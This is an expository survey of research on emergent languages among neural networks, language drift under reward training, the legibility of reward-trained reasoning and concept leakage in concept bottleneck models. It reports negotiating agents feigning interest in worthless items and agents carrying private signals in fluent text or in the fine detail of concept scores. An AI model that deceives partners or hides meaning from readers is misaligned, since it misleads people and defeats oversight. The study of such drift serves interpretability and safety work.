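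In Kottur's table, structured codes seem to work much better on new objects, but the three versions also differ in vocabulary and memory. Kaszyński compared runs with the same set-up and found a small advantage, with structured codes scoring 79.3 per cent on new combinations and the others 75.9 per cent. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports that codes can work on new combinations without such structure, though new receivers usually learned the structured ones faster. However, *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) shows with hand-made codes that an unstructured one can be as quick to learn, and suggests that the preference for structure may reflect a human bias.

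Training on reward can also fail to produce a useful code. When Capone trained networks on all the rules at once, the speaker sent nearly the same message every time, and the executor solved only 2.3 per cent of unfamiliar rules. This failure sustains itself because the executor learns to ignore a constant message, after which changing the message cannot earn a reward. Starting with single-step rules raised the score to 15.8 per cent, while adding a reward for messages that depend on the input raised it to 15.0 per cent. The successful codes still did not combine names in an obvious way, as the message for a two-step rule contained the name of one of its steps in only 4 per cent of cases.

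A shared vocabulary can also develop without any internal structure. Lazaridou and Baroni describe networks that used different codes for the same meaning depending on their role in the game. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations in which every network both spoke and listened, and listeners learned to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. The populations settled on shared symbols, and more widely shared codes were easier to learn. Each message was a single symbol, so the experiment does not show how codes acquire parts.

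A network's language can have structure and still be unreadable to people. Baroni (2020), in *Rat big, cat eaten! Ideas for a useful deep-agent protolanguage*, imagines a network that says "baama" for a red triangle. The word might combine "baa" for red with "ma" for triangle, or it might be a single name for the whole object, and one example isn't enough to tell which. He also imagines a language that forms phrases by interleaving the letters of its words. It would combine its words for "red" and "car" by a fixed rule, but a person looking at the resulting phrase would see neither word.

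## English that changes meaning when agents are trained on a task

The networks in Kottur's game began with symbols that meant nothing. In other experiments, networks first learn English from human examples and then train on a task with rewards. They write their messages in English words, so a reader has good reason to assume the words have their usual meanings. Researchers call it language drift when grammar breaks down or words change meaning during the reward training.

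### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks to exchange messages in English with a partner and agree on how to divide a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each negotiator had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole pool. If the two then recorded different deals, both scored zero.

A network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. It then negotiated with a copy of itself and was trained by reinforcement learning, with its score as the reward. The researchers kept the other copy fixed because updating both copies "led to divergence from human language". A fixed partner can't learn a new meaning for a word, so a negotiator usually gains nothing by using one. As a further precaution, the researchers followed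 every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on human dialogues.

The network's English still moved slightly away from the human examples. The network's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts what people write, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues caution that this may reflect different choices about what to say rather than worse English.

The reward-trained negotiator averaged 7.1 points against the fixed copy it had trained with, which averaged 4.2. It averaged only 4.3 against people, less than the 4.7 of the network trained only to imitate humans, because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal. Its advantage therefore depended on its training partner. Either tougher bargaining or a change in language could explain this.

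Some negotiators also pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so they could later give it up as a concession. This deception uses ordinary English rather than a private code, and it works because the partner takes the words in their usual sense.

### The story of the secret language

In the paper, the divergence from English is the reason for a training decision. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI* traces the press story to a Co.Design article about whether researchers should let AI agents develop their own language. The article quoted two bots, Bob and Alice, including a repetitive line that begins "Balls have zero to me to me to me". IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* said that Facebook had reportedly shut down an AI engine after it began speaking to itself in a made-up language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*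 (2017), a rebuttal of the coverage, also cites The Sun asking whether machines were taking over and an Australian television channel declaring an "artificial intelligence emergency".

A Facebook spokesperson quoted in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* said the researchers stopped the bots from creating their own language because it was not what they had set out to study. The system was experimental and not part of any product. According to BOOM, Lewis told Co.Design that his team wanted bots that could talk to people. Keeping one partner fixed during training served that purpose, and the paper's negotiators were trained this way.

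The Register thought the bots' exchange hardly counted as a language, but the printed lines alone don't show whether it was one. The repeated "to me" might be a malfunction, or it might signal to the partner how many balls the bot is trying to get. Researchers could use a test like the one Lowe and colleagues used, changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the partner's decision changes.

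### From French to German by way of English

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because no turn has a single correct message, but a translation can be compared with a correct one. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked two translation networks, one that turns a French sentence into English and another that turns that English into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. The researchers then trained them together on captions of 30,000 photographs, with each caption available in all three languages, but showed neither network the correct English caption.

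The first network sent the second an English message, and its reward was the probability that the second then assigned to the correct German sentence. The second network was trained at the same time to raise that probability. The English message was therefore a bottleneck between encoder and decoder, and the reward didn't depend on whether the message was good English.

Lee and colleagues tried two additions. One was a fluency reward from a language model, a network that estimates how probable a piece of text is:

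$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{message}) + \beta \log p_{LM}(\text{message})$$

Here $p_B$ is the second translator's probability, $p_{LM}$ is the language model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to fluency. The other addition was grounding, a reward from a separate network that scores how well the English message matches the photograph.

The table gives BLEU scores, which measure the overlap of words and phrases with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model in these runs was trained on Wikipedia text.

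| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks, German reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| German reward and grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| German reward and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| German reward, fluency and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the German reward alone, the German score rose by 8.2 points while the English score fell by more than half. Most of the German improvement did not require drift, since training only the second network raised the German score by 6.1 points and left the English unchanged. The system with both additions had the best German score, yet it kept much more of its English than the system trained with the German reward alone.

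In one run, the first network used "punk" to mean "child". For a French sentence about a child sitting on a rock, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second network produced correct German for "a child is sitting on a rock". Nothing in the training data linked "punk" with children. Among 35 test captions whose correct English included "child", the network used "punk" 15 times. This is the same kind of change as "dog" coming to mean water, but observed in a trained system.

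The fluency reward reduced such substitutions but did not eliminate them. It can't guarantee the right meaning, because the second term of the formula contains the message but not the French sentence, so a fluent mistranslation such as "A punk is sitting on a rock" can still score well. Lee and colleagues give an extreme example in which the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion" and the network sends a fluent sentence about democracy.

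The system trained for fluency without grounding produced messages that a language model scored as slightly more probable than those of the system trained for both, but they were further from the correct English. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the fluency-only system wrote "a old man in a jacket", and the German also left out the colour. With grounding, both the English and the German included the colour. Lee and colleagues found no substitutions like "punk" in the grounded system.

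The fluency reward still accounted for most of the recovery in English. Grounding without the fluency reward raised the English score by less than 2 points, and training the language model on photograph captions instead of Wikipedia helped more than adding grounding did. Grounding still added about 1.2 points when the language model was trained on both kinds of text, so it had some benefit even with a better fluency reward. But BLEU counts matching words, so it doesn't show how much of a change in score comes from meaning rather than phrasing.

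### Drift in form, meaning and use

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished three kinds of drift. In their game, a speaker described one of two cartoon scenes in English, and a listener had to pick the one described. The scenes showed characters called Mike and Jenny camping, playing or meeting bears.

In structural drift, the form of the language breaks down. One speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. A language model can detect this because the text is improbable. Semantic drift changes what words mean, as when a speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" and used "tree" to mean the ground. That sentence is grammatical, so detecting the drift requires comparing the sentence with the picture.

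Pragmatic drift is a change in how a speaker uses true, well-formed sentences. In one round, the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or darker pixels in the target picture, but they did not test which. Checking the grammar or comparing the sentence with the target would not reveal the drift, because every word keeps its ordinary meaning and the statement is true. The researchers looked for this drift by comparing how often the trained listener and a human listener succeeded with the same speaker.

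### Choosing a sentence instead of changing the writer

Most of the speakers started from a captioner, a network trained on human descriptions to write a sentence about one picture. A captioner doesn't receive the other picture, so it may mention something that both pictures share. Lazaridou and colleagues compared two ways of using reward to make the descriptions more helpful. The first updates the captioner. The second freezes it, has it write 20 candidate sentences and trains a small additional network to choose among them.

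The table gives success rates on pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would succeed half the time. Each speaker had trained together with its own listener.

| Speaker | With its own listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner without reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner updated on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the original captioner | 79% | 69% |
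| Captioner updated on reward and human captions together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioner with a trained chooser | 92% | 81% |
| Frozen captioner with a chooser that predicts the listener's response | 83% | 86% |
| No training in English | 98% | 50% |

Training the captioner on reward made it communicate better with its own listener but worse with people. The penalty in the third row limited this effect. Training models to write explanations of model activations uses a similar penalty, together with a warm start.

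Training the captioner's weights on reward can change the probability of any word in any sentence. A chooser only picks which of 20 candidate sentences the listener receives, so its choice can convey at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. The candidates also come from a network that was not trained on reward, so most are normal English and fit the picture.

Freezing the captioner limits drift but does not rule it out. A system with a frozen captioner still produced "The tent is in the tree". If the captioner sometimes makes such a mistake, the chooser can favour the mistaken sentence whenever it helps the listener.

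To remove such mistakes, Lazaridou and colleagues had the speaker choose among human-written captions of the target picture, so every available message was fluent and true. When only the speaker learned from reward, its listener succeeded 88 per cent of the time and people succeeded 92 per cent. When both agents could also adjust the networks that processed their images, the listener's success rate rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88. The agents were using something in the choice of caption that people could not. Correct English therefore doesn't rule out a private convention, although a speaker limited to true captions can mislead people far less than one that rewrites its language.

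Lazaridou and colleagues also replaced the learning listener with a fixed one trained on human captions, much as Lewis and colleagues had fixed one negotiator. The fixed listener helped some systems but not all. People's success rose from 69 to 75 per cent with the updated captioner that had the penalty and from 81 to 86 per cent with the first type of chooser, but it fell from 71 to 68 per cent with the speaker trained on reward and captions together.

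### One executor with several instructors

Word meanings stay fairly stable partly because people use the same words with many others and for many purposes. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) asked whether this would also keep meanings stable for neural networks.

They began with a game in which an instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". An executor then presses one of two buttons. The triangle requires red and the square requires blue. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the right command and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor obeys it. Reward training changes them at the rates

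$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} = \theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \theta_I - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each agent adapts to what the other does. Suppose the executor obeys 60 per cent of the time but the instructor sends the right command only 30 per cent of the time. The instructor starts to improve at a rate of 0.1, while the executor becomes less obedient at a rate of 0.2. The executor's probability of obeying falls below one half before the instructor's probability of sending the right command rises above it, and training ends with "push red" meaning blue and both agents earning full reward. Jacob and colleagues prove that the meanings reverse whenever the two starting probabilities add up to less than 1, even if the executor began with the correct meanings.

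Jacob and colleagues then add a second instructor whose game has the opposite rule, so the triangle requires blue. Both instructors use the same executor and start with the same habits. A habit that is wrong in one game is right in the other, so their effects on the executor cancel out at first. If the executor obeys more than half the time, each instructor learns to send the command that gets the right button in its own game, and both games then reward obedience. The researchers prove that meanings never reverse in this case, but only for agents that each have one adjustable number and whose design assumes that different messages lead to different actions.

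A harder test used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor issues commands such as "attack with dragon" and an executor controls the army. Both first learned from human games and were then trained to win. The instructor could choose only from 500 common human commands, so its grammar could not drift. In multitask training, one executor worked with three instructors, each playing a version of the game with different unit strengths.

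An executor that has kept the human meanings of words should work with an instructor it did not train with. The table gives the percentage of games won with such instructors.

| Instructor and game | Executor trained on one game | The same, with three times the training | Executor trained on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people, original rules | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Trained on variant D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
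| Trained on variant E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained on variant F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

Multitask training gives the executor an advantage of 1.5 to 4.2 points over a single-game executor with the same total amount of practice (middle column). The advantage is 12 to 15 points when both train for the standard time per game, but the multitask executor then gets three times as much practice because it trains on three games. Winning also depends on skill, so these figures measure meaning only indirectly.

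Jacob and colleagues therefore also checked which unit the executor built when a command named one. For each type of unit a command could name, they measured the probability that the executor built a different type, then added these probabilities together. The total would be 0 if the executor always built the named unit. It was 2.98 for the single-game executor and 1.98 for the multitask one, so multitask training reduced the drift in meaning, but much of it remained.

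The meaning of "swordman" had shifted particularly far towards "spearman". Jacob and colleagues suggest that spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that misread the command won more often. If so, the changed word need not carry any information about the game, because the executor does better by ignoring what the instructor asked for.

### Teaching each new student briefly

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, borrowed an idea from research on how human languages pass between generations. A learner who hears only a limited sample of a language picks up regular patterns more easily than isolated quirks. Their method repeats a cycle, here applied to the translation game:

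1. Copy the current pair of networks, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time. Their English may start to drift.
3. Have the first teacher write English messages for a set of French sentences.
4. Train the first student to imitate those messages, but stop before it can memorise them.
5. Train the second student to translate the first student's messages into German, then start again.

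The students keep what they have learned from one cycle to the next, which is why the method is called "seeded". The brief imitation in step 4 should pass on improvements that follow a pattern and filter out many of the teacher's oddities.

Before joint training, the English score was 29.4 and the German score was 15.7. Ordinary joint training raised German by 11.3 points but lowered English by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised German by 12.6 points and kept English at its original level. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing human translations into every training step. English drifted when these translations had a small weight. Larger weights kept English good, but German ended 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

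In most cycles, a language model gave the student's English a higher probability than its teacher's, which supports the idea that imitation filters out irregular language. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and returned to ordinary reward training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising, so reward training was still pushing the English to drift.

To check meaning, the researchers had a separate network use each English message to pick the right photograph from 20. The network's accuracy stayed constant during seeded iterated learning, while the fluency measure improved by 11 per cent. The method therefore made the English more normal but not more accurate. It does not check the English against the French or the photograph, so a consistent substitution, such as "punk" for every child, could presumably survive imitation.

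### Reasoning that only has to reach the right answer

Large language models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, and in the simplest form nothing scores the reasoning. The same model writes the reasoning and uses it to reach the answer, so the model is both encoder and decoder. Any change to its weights can affect both roles.

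In their October 2026 preprint *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller compared this method with supervised training on human-written solutions. They trained three small models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) on school mathematics problems, running each method five times per model.

Sullivan and Koller's evidence that word meanings changed consists of example solutions. In one, John takes a dog to a groomer, who charges $100 and gives a 30 per cent discount. The reward-trained Llama model writes that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracts the discount and correctly gives the cost of grooming as $70. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change in what "the cost of the dog" means. It could equally be a careless phrase from a model that solved only 23 per cent of the problems. Lee and colleagues counted how often "punk" recurred with its new meaning, but Sullivan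 and Koller don't do this for their phrase, and they describe their examples as anecdotal. Some of the supervised solutions they print also contain nonsense, including "10 - 15 = 5".

They mainly measure legibility, not word meaning. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the start to nine tenths of the way through, and gave the fragments to three other small language models without the original question. These three models had to predict the answer that the first model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. The table compares reward training with supervised training, and a negative legibility score means that the three models did worse on the reward-trained model's reasoning.

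| Model | Correct answers before training | After supervised training | After reward training | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 1% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 20% | 63% | 79% | 0.02 |

The differences hardly changed when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. They argue that drift occurs when a model must learn new behaviour to earn reward. Qwen could already solve many of the problems but often lost credit because it kept writing further questions and answers, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow, while Qwen's didn't. This fits the argument, but the three models also differ in design, size and ability, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

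Lower legibility could also have several causes. The supervised models learned to write like the human solutions, and the readers may have trained on similar text, so they could find the supervised models' reasoning easier to follow just because it is familiar. A reader might also fail because the reasoning is badly organised or because the model's next step is a mistake that is hard to predict. The study used no human readers.

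Sullivan and Koller tested whether the models used what they wrote. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another problem, the original answer became much less probable. This shows that the content matters, but the swap removes the ordinary meaning along with any private meaning. Changing the wording while keeping the ordinary meaning, as in the synonym test, would separate the two.

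They also offer a mathematical argument that preventing drift must limit reward. Drift in their definition is the average distance between the model's output and human output:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $P$ gives the probability that people produce each combination of reasoning and answer, and $\pi$ gives the same probability for the model. $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it becomes very large when the model almost never produces a combination that people sometimes produce.

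Drift also rises when a model makes fewer mistakes than people. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10 per cent of the time and a model gets it wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but its reasoning is exactly like theirs both in right solutions and in wrong ones. Its drift is about 0.2 bits. If it is wrong one time in a million, its drift is about 1.5 bits, and if it is never wrong, its drift is infinite, even if every solution is in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept human reasoning but gave correct answers would have to interpret that reasoning differently. Their reply doesn't apply to a model that writes correct reasoning in ordinary English.

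The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning reduces performance, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the claim experimentally. They cite a result from DeepSeek-R1, in which a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but slightly less effective. In the translation game, by contrast, the constraints that preserved English also improved the German translations.

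## Concept scores that carry more than the named concept

A concept bottleneck model turns an image into scores for named concepts, such as "yellow wings" or "bone spur", and uses only those scores to reach a final answer, such as a bird's species. The names give readers an obvious interpretation of each score. Researchers call it concept leakage when a score contains information about the final answer beyond what its named concept conveys. The label can keep its ordinary meaning, unlike "punk" in the translation game. For example, a high score for "yellow wings" can still mean yellow wings while its second decimal place identifies the species.

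### Two stages and three ways to train them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design and tested it on two tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species from 11,788 photographs by first predicting 112 yes-or-no attributes. The other was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays by first predicting ten features that radiologists assess, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint.

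The encoder is a concept network $g$, which turns an image $x$ into scores. The decoder is a classifier $f$, which turns the scores into an answer. Each training image comes with the correct answer $y$ and the true value $c_j$ of every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts and $f$ learns to answer from their true values. The classifier receives $g$'s scores only once training is over.
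- In sequential training, $g$ learns in the same way and then stays fixed while $f$ learns to answer from its scores.
- In joint training, both learn together by minimizing

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $i$ indexes the images, $L_Y$ penalizes wrong final answers, $L_{C_j}$ penalizes wrong scores for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept penalties. Only joint training adjusts the concept network to make the classifier's task easier.

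| Training | Species wrong | Concepts wrong, birds | Error in x-ray grade (scale 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

On the bird data, joint training closed most of the gap with an ordinary network, and its concept scores were as accurate as those from the other methods. A reader could not detect leakage from these figures.

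### Yellow wings at 0.92 and 0.88

Suppose two equally common species both have yellow wings. The concept network scores "yellow wings" at 0.92 for every photograph of the first species and 0.88 for every photograph of the second. A reader correctly concludes from either score that the bird has yellow wings. A classifier that separates the scores at 0.90 also identifies the species every time. Rounding the scores to yes or no makes both yes, so the classifier can do no better than chance and its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

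Joint training barely penalizes this signal. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores of 0.92 and 0.88 give an average loss of 0.1056, compared with 0.1054 if both were 0.90. The signal adds only about 0.00025 to the concept loss, but it can reduce the loss on the final answer from 0.69, the value for a coin-toss guess, to nearly zero. The weight on the concept loss, $\lambda$, would have to be about 2,800 for the penalty to outweigh that reduction, and Koh and colleagues set it to 0.01 for birds. As with the faint texture in CycleGAN's maps, the variation is too small to change what a reader concludes.

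The order of two scores can also carry information. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a network that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs. Both animals have fur and tails, but the classifier can tell them apart by which score is higher.

### Accurate answers from irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when training did not reward the concept network for helping the classifier. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits, excluding fours and fives, to score each image for "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was always no, so the correct labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. They then froze this network and trained a classifier to make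 that distinction from its scores. The classifier was 69 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A score depends on where an image lies relative to the network's boundary for the concept, so images that look different get slightly different scores even when the concept is clearly absent from all of them. The "is a 4" score correlated strongly (−0.72) with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone could predict whether a digit was odd or even 86 per cent of the time.

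In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts. Each concept split the images into two groups according to a random weighted sum of their pixels. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
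| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Using yes-or-no values lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points, but not to chance, because many yes-or-no answers together can describe an image quite well, whatever the questions are. A model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts matter to the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even if a score for "increased tremors" helps a model diagnose Parkinson's disease, this would not show that tremors and the disease occur together in the data.

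Leakage grew when the list of concepts left out one that the task needed. In an artificial task, the model had to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but only the first two had named concepts. The third number decides the answer whenever the first two disagree, so the true values of the two concepts allow at most 75 per cent accuracy. A jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent. Either of its concept scores ranked an example with a positive third number above one with a negative third number about 75 per cent of the time, whereas a score with no information about the third number would do so 50 per cent of the time.

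Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unnamed score for the missing information. This score did not reliably represent the third number, and the two named scores still leaked. A spare channel therefore does not guarantee that training will put the extra information there, although the separate code for shoe colour in Augmented CycleGAN had worked better.

### Whether a score depends on the right part of the image

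Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, limited the x-ray model to one concept at a time and compared it with an "oracle", a predictor that received the concept's true value. Across the ten concepts, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained model's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. The joint model's error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so it predicted nearly as well from a single score as from all ten.

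The sequential model stayed much closer to the oracle, with errors from 0.56 to 0.76. Margeloiu and colleagues explain that its concept network has no incentive to learn about the final answer. The sequential model's error was still slightly below the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts and equal to it for the tenth, which fits the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found without joint training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as mitigating leakage, which seems right if that means reducing leakage rather than preventing it.

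Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so the classifier's influence on training can't be the only cause. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports a similar mismatch and that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps.

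Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may not suit these models. The labels are another possible cause. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, even when a photograph did not show the part in question. A network can match these labels by recognising the species from the whole bird and producing that species' usual leg colour. The model would then be inferring leg colour from species, although it appears to infer species from leg colour. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) therefore recommends tests on images that people have labelled individually.

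### Measuring leakage in bits

One current measure, concept-task leakage, compares a score with the true value of its concept. For concept $j$ it is

$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) - I(C_j; Y)$$

where $\hat{C}_j$ is the score, $C_j$ is the true value and $Y$ is the final answer. $I$ is information in Shannon's sense, measured in bits. The model's overall result is the average over its concepts.

Suppose there are four equally common bird species, two of which have yellow wings. Identifying a bird's species takes two bits of information. The true value of "yellow wings" supplies one bit because it halves the possibilities. If the scores for the four species are 0.92, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.08, the score supplies both bits, so the leakage is one bit. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduces the leakage to zero. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, is based on the same comparison for the information that two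 concepts give about each other.

A score that ignored wing colour and instead separated the two large species from the two small ones would also supply one bit about the species, so the subtraction would give zero leakage. The measure is therefore informative only if researchers also check that the scores match their concepts. They also have to estimate the information in a continuous score from a limited number of examples.

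*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-task leakage for four designs, each from a single training run. Leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs that represent each concept as a list of numbers. The fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores do not explain its answers. As in Lowe and colleagues' games, the information a message contains is separate from the message's effect on the receiver.

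### Keeping uncertainty without the private signal

Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty. If a branch hides most of a wing, a score of 0.6 is more informative than a plain yes. Havasi and colleagues keep this information by treating the score as a probability. Their program draws many lists of yes-or-no values, with "yellow wings" set to yes in 60 per cent of them, runs the classifier on each list and averages the answers. The classifier was trained on true values, so it has not learned to extract hidden information from the difference between 0.92 and 0.88.

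*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses a similar approach, making repeated predictions with random parts of the concept network switched off. On artificial data whose concepts were irrelevant to the answer, graded scores still gave high accuracy. Averaging the rounded predictions reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, which is chance level. Averaging the predictions without rounding gave higher accuracy than this, which suggests that some leakage remained.

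Havasi and colleagues give two reasons why models with yes-or-no concepts tend to be less accurate. One is that the list may be incomplete. They add a side-channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, which the program can leave out when a user needs an answer based only on the named ones. They also estimate how complete the named list is:

$$\frac{I(Y; C)}{I(Y; C, X)}$$

The numerator is the information that the true concepts give about the answer, and the denominator is the information that the concepts and the image give about it together. If a photograph always identifies one of the four species and "yellow wings" is the only concept, the ratio is one half.

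The other reason is that most concept networks predict each concept separately. If a network gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of one half each for an unclear photograph, sampling them separately produces an animal with both a quarter of the time. Havasi and colleagues instead predict the concepts in order, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones, so that predicting fur can rule out scales. They report that the two changes made yes-or-no models competitive with leaky ones. Predicting in order is slow, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a later method that avoids the delay by modeling all the concepts together.

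### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who notices a wrong score can replace it with the right value and run the classifier again. This tests whether the classifier uses the concept as named. In the yellow-wings example, a score of 1 is correct for both species, but setting it puts every bird above the 0.90 boundary. The classifier then predicts the first species for every bird, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

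Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the recorded concept values. On x-rays, correcting only two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best. Its classifier then does the same thing as Margeloiu and colleagues' oracle, whose error with all ten concepts was 0.16. A joint model with $\lambda$ reduced to 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true values, so its classifier had evidently learned to use the scores as something other than plain concept values.

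A correction can fail because a classifier trained on scores between 0.1 and 0.9 has never seen an exact 1, so the failure doesn't prove that the scores contain a private code. In most of the bird models, the classifier received numbers with no upper limit, and Koh and colleagues had to choose a high value to stand for "yes". When they trained a joint model to pass on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the share of birds it misidentified before correction rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

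A successful correction is also limited evidence, because uncorrected scores may still contain leaked information. A user can also set a correct score to a false value and check whether the answer changes as the concept implies. If removing a bone spur from the scores barely affects a diagnosis of severe arthritis, the bone spur was not an important reason for the diagnosis.

### Whether all extra information is harmful

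A concept score can leak information even when its uncertainty is justified. Suppose the second species has paler wings, so the lower score of 0.88 reflects real doubt about their colour. The score may be an accurate probability and still let the classifier identify the species.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that designers should allow some leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. He calls leakage benign when the extra information makes up for what the list lacks and sits apart from the values that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a loss for wrong answers given after the program has replaced every concept with its true value:

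$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

The replacement removes any signal in the fine detail of the named scores. To lower this loss, the classifier has to use the concepts' true values and get any other information from elsewhere.

His main test used the bird photographs with only 22 attributes. A leaky model with 500 unnamed numbers beside the 22 scores, trained with the extra loss, identified 73 per cent of birds correctly. An independently trained model without the unnamed numbers identified 48 per cent, though the two models' concept scores were about equally accurate. Corrections also improved the leaky model. Some other leaky models had stopped benefiting from corrections when the list of concepts was incomplete, and the extra loss restored the benefit.

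Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and independent models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent models. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0. This is good evidence that the leaky model's most important inputs were named concepts. It does not show how much the 500 unnamed numbers contributed together, since many small weights can add up. The 25-point gain in accuracy suggests that they contributed a lot.

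He replies that an incomplete list can give only a partial explanation in any model, leaky or not. But when a classifier receives only yes-or-no values, a reader can trace its answer entirely to those values, even if the answer is wrong. If the classifier uses 500 unnamed numbers, the reader can't do this but still knows where those numbers are, as with the separate code in Augmented CycleGAN.

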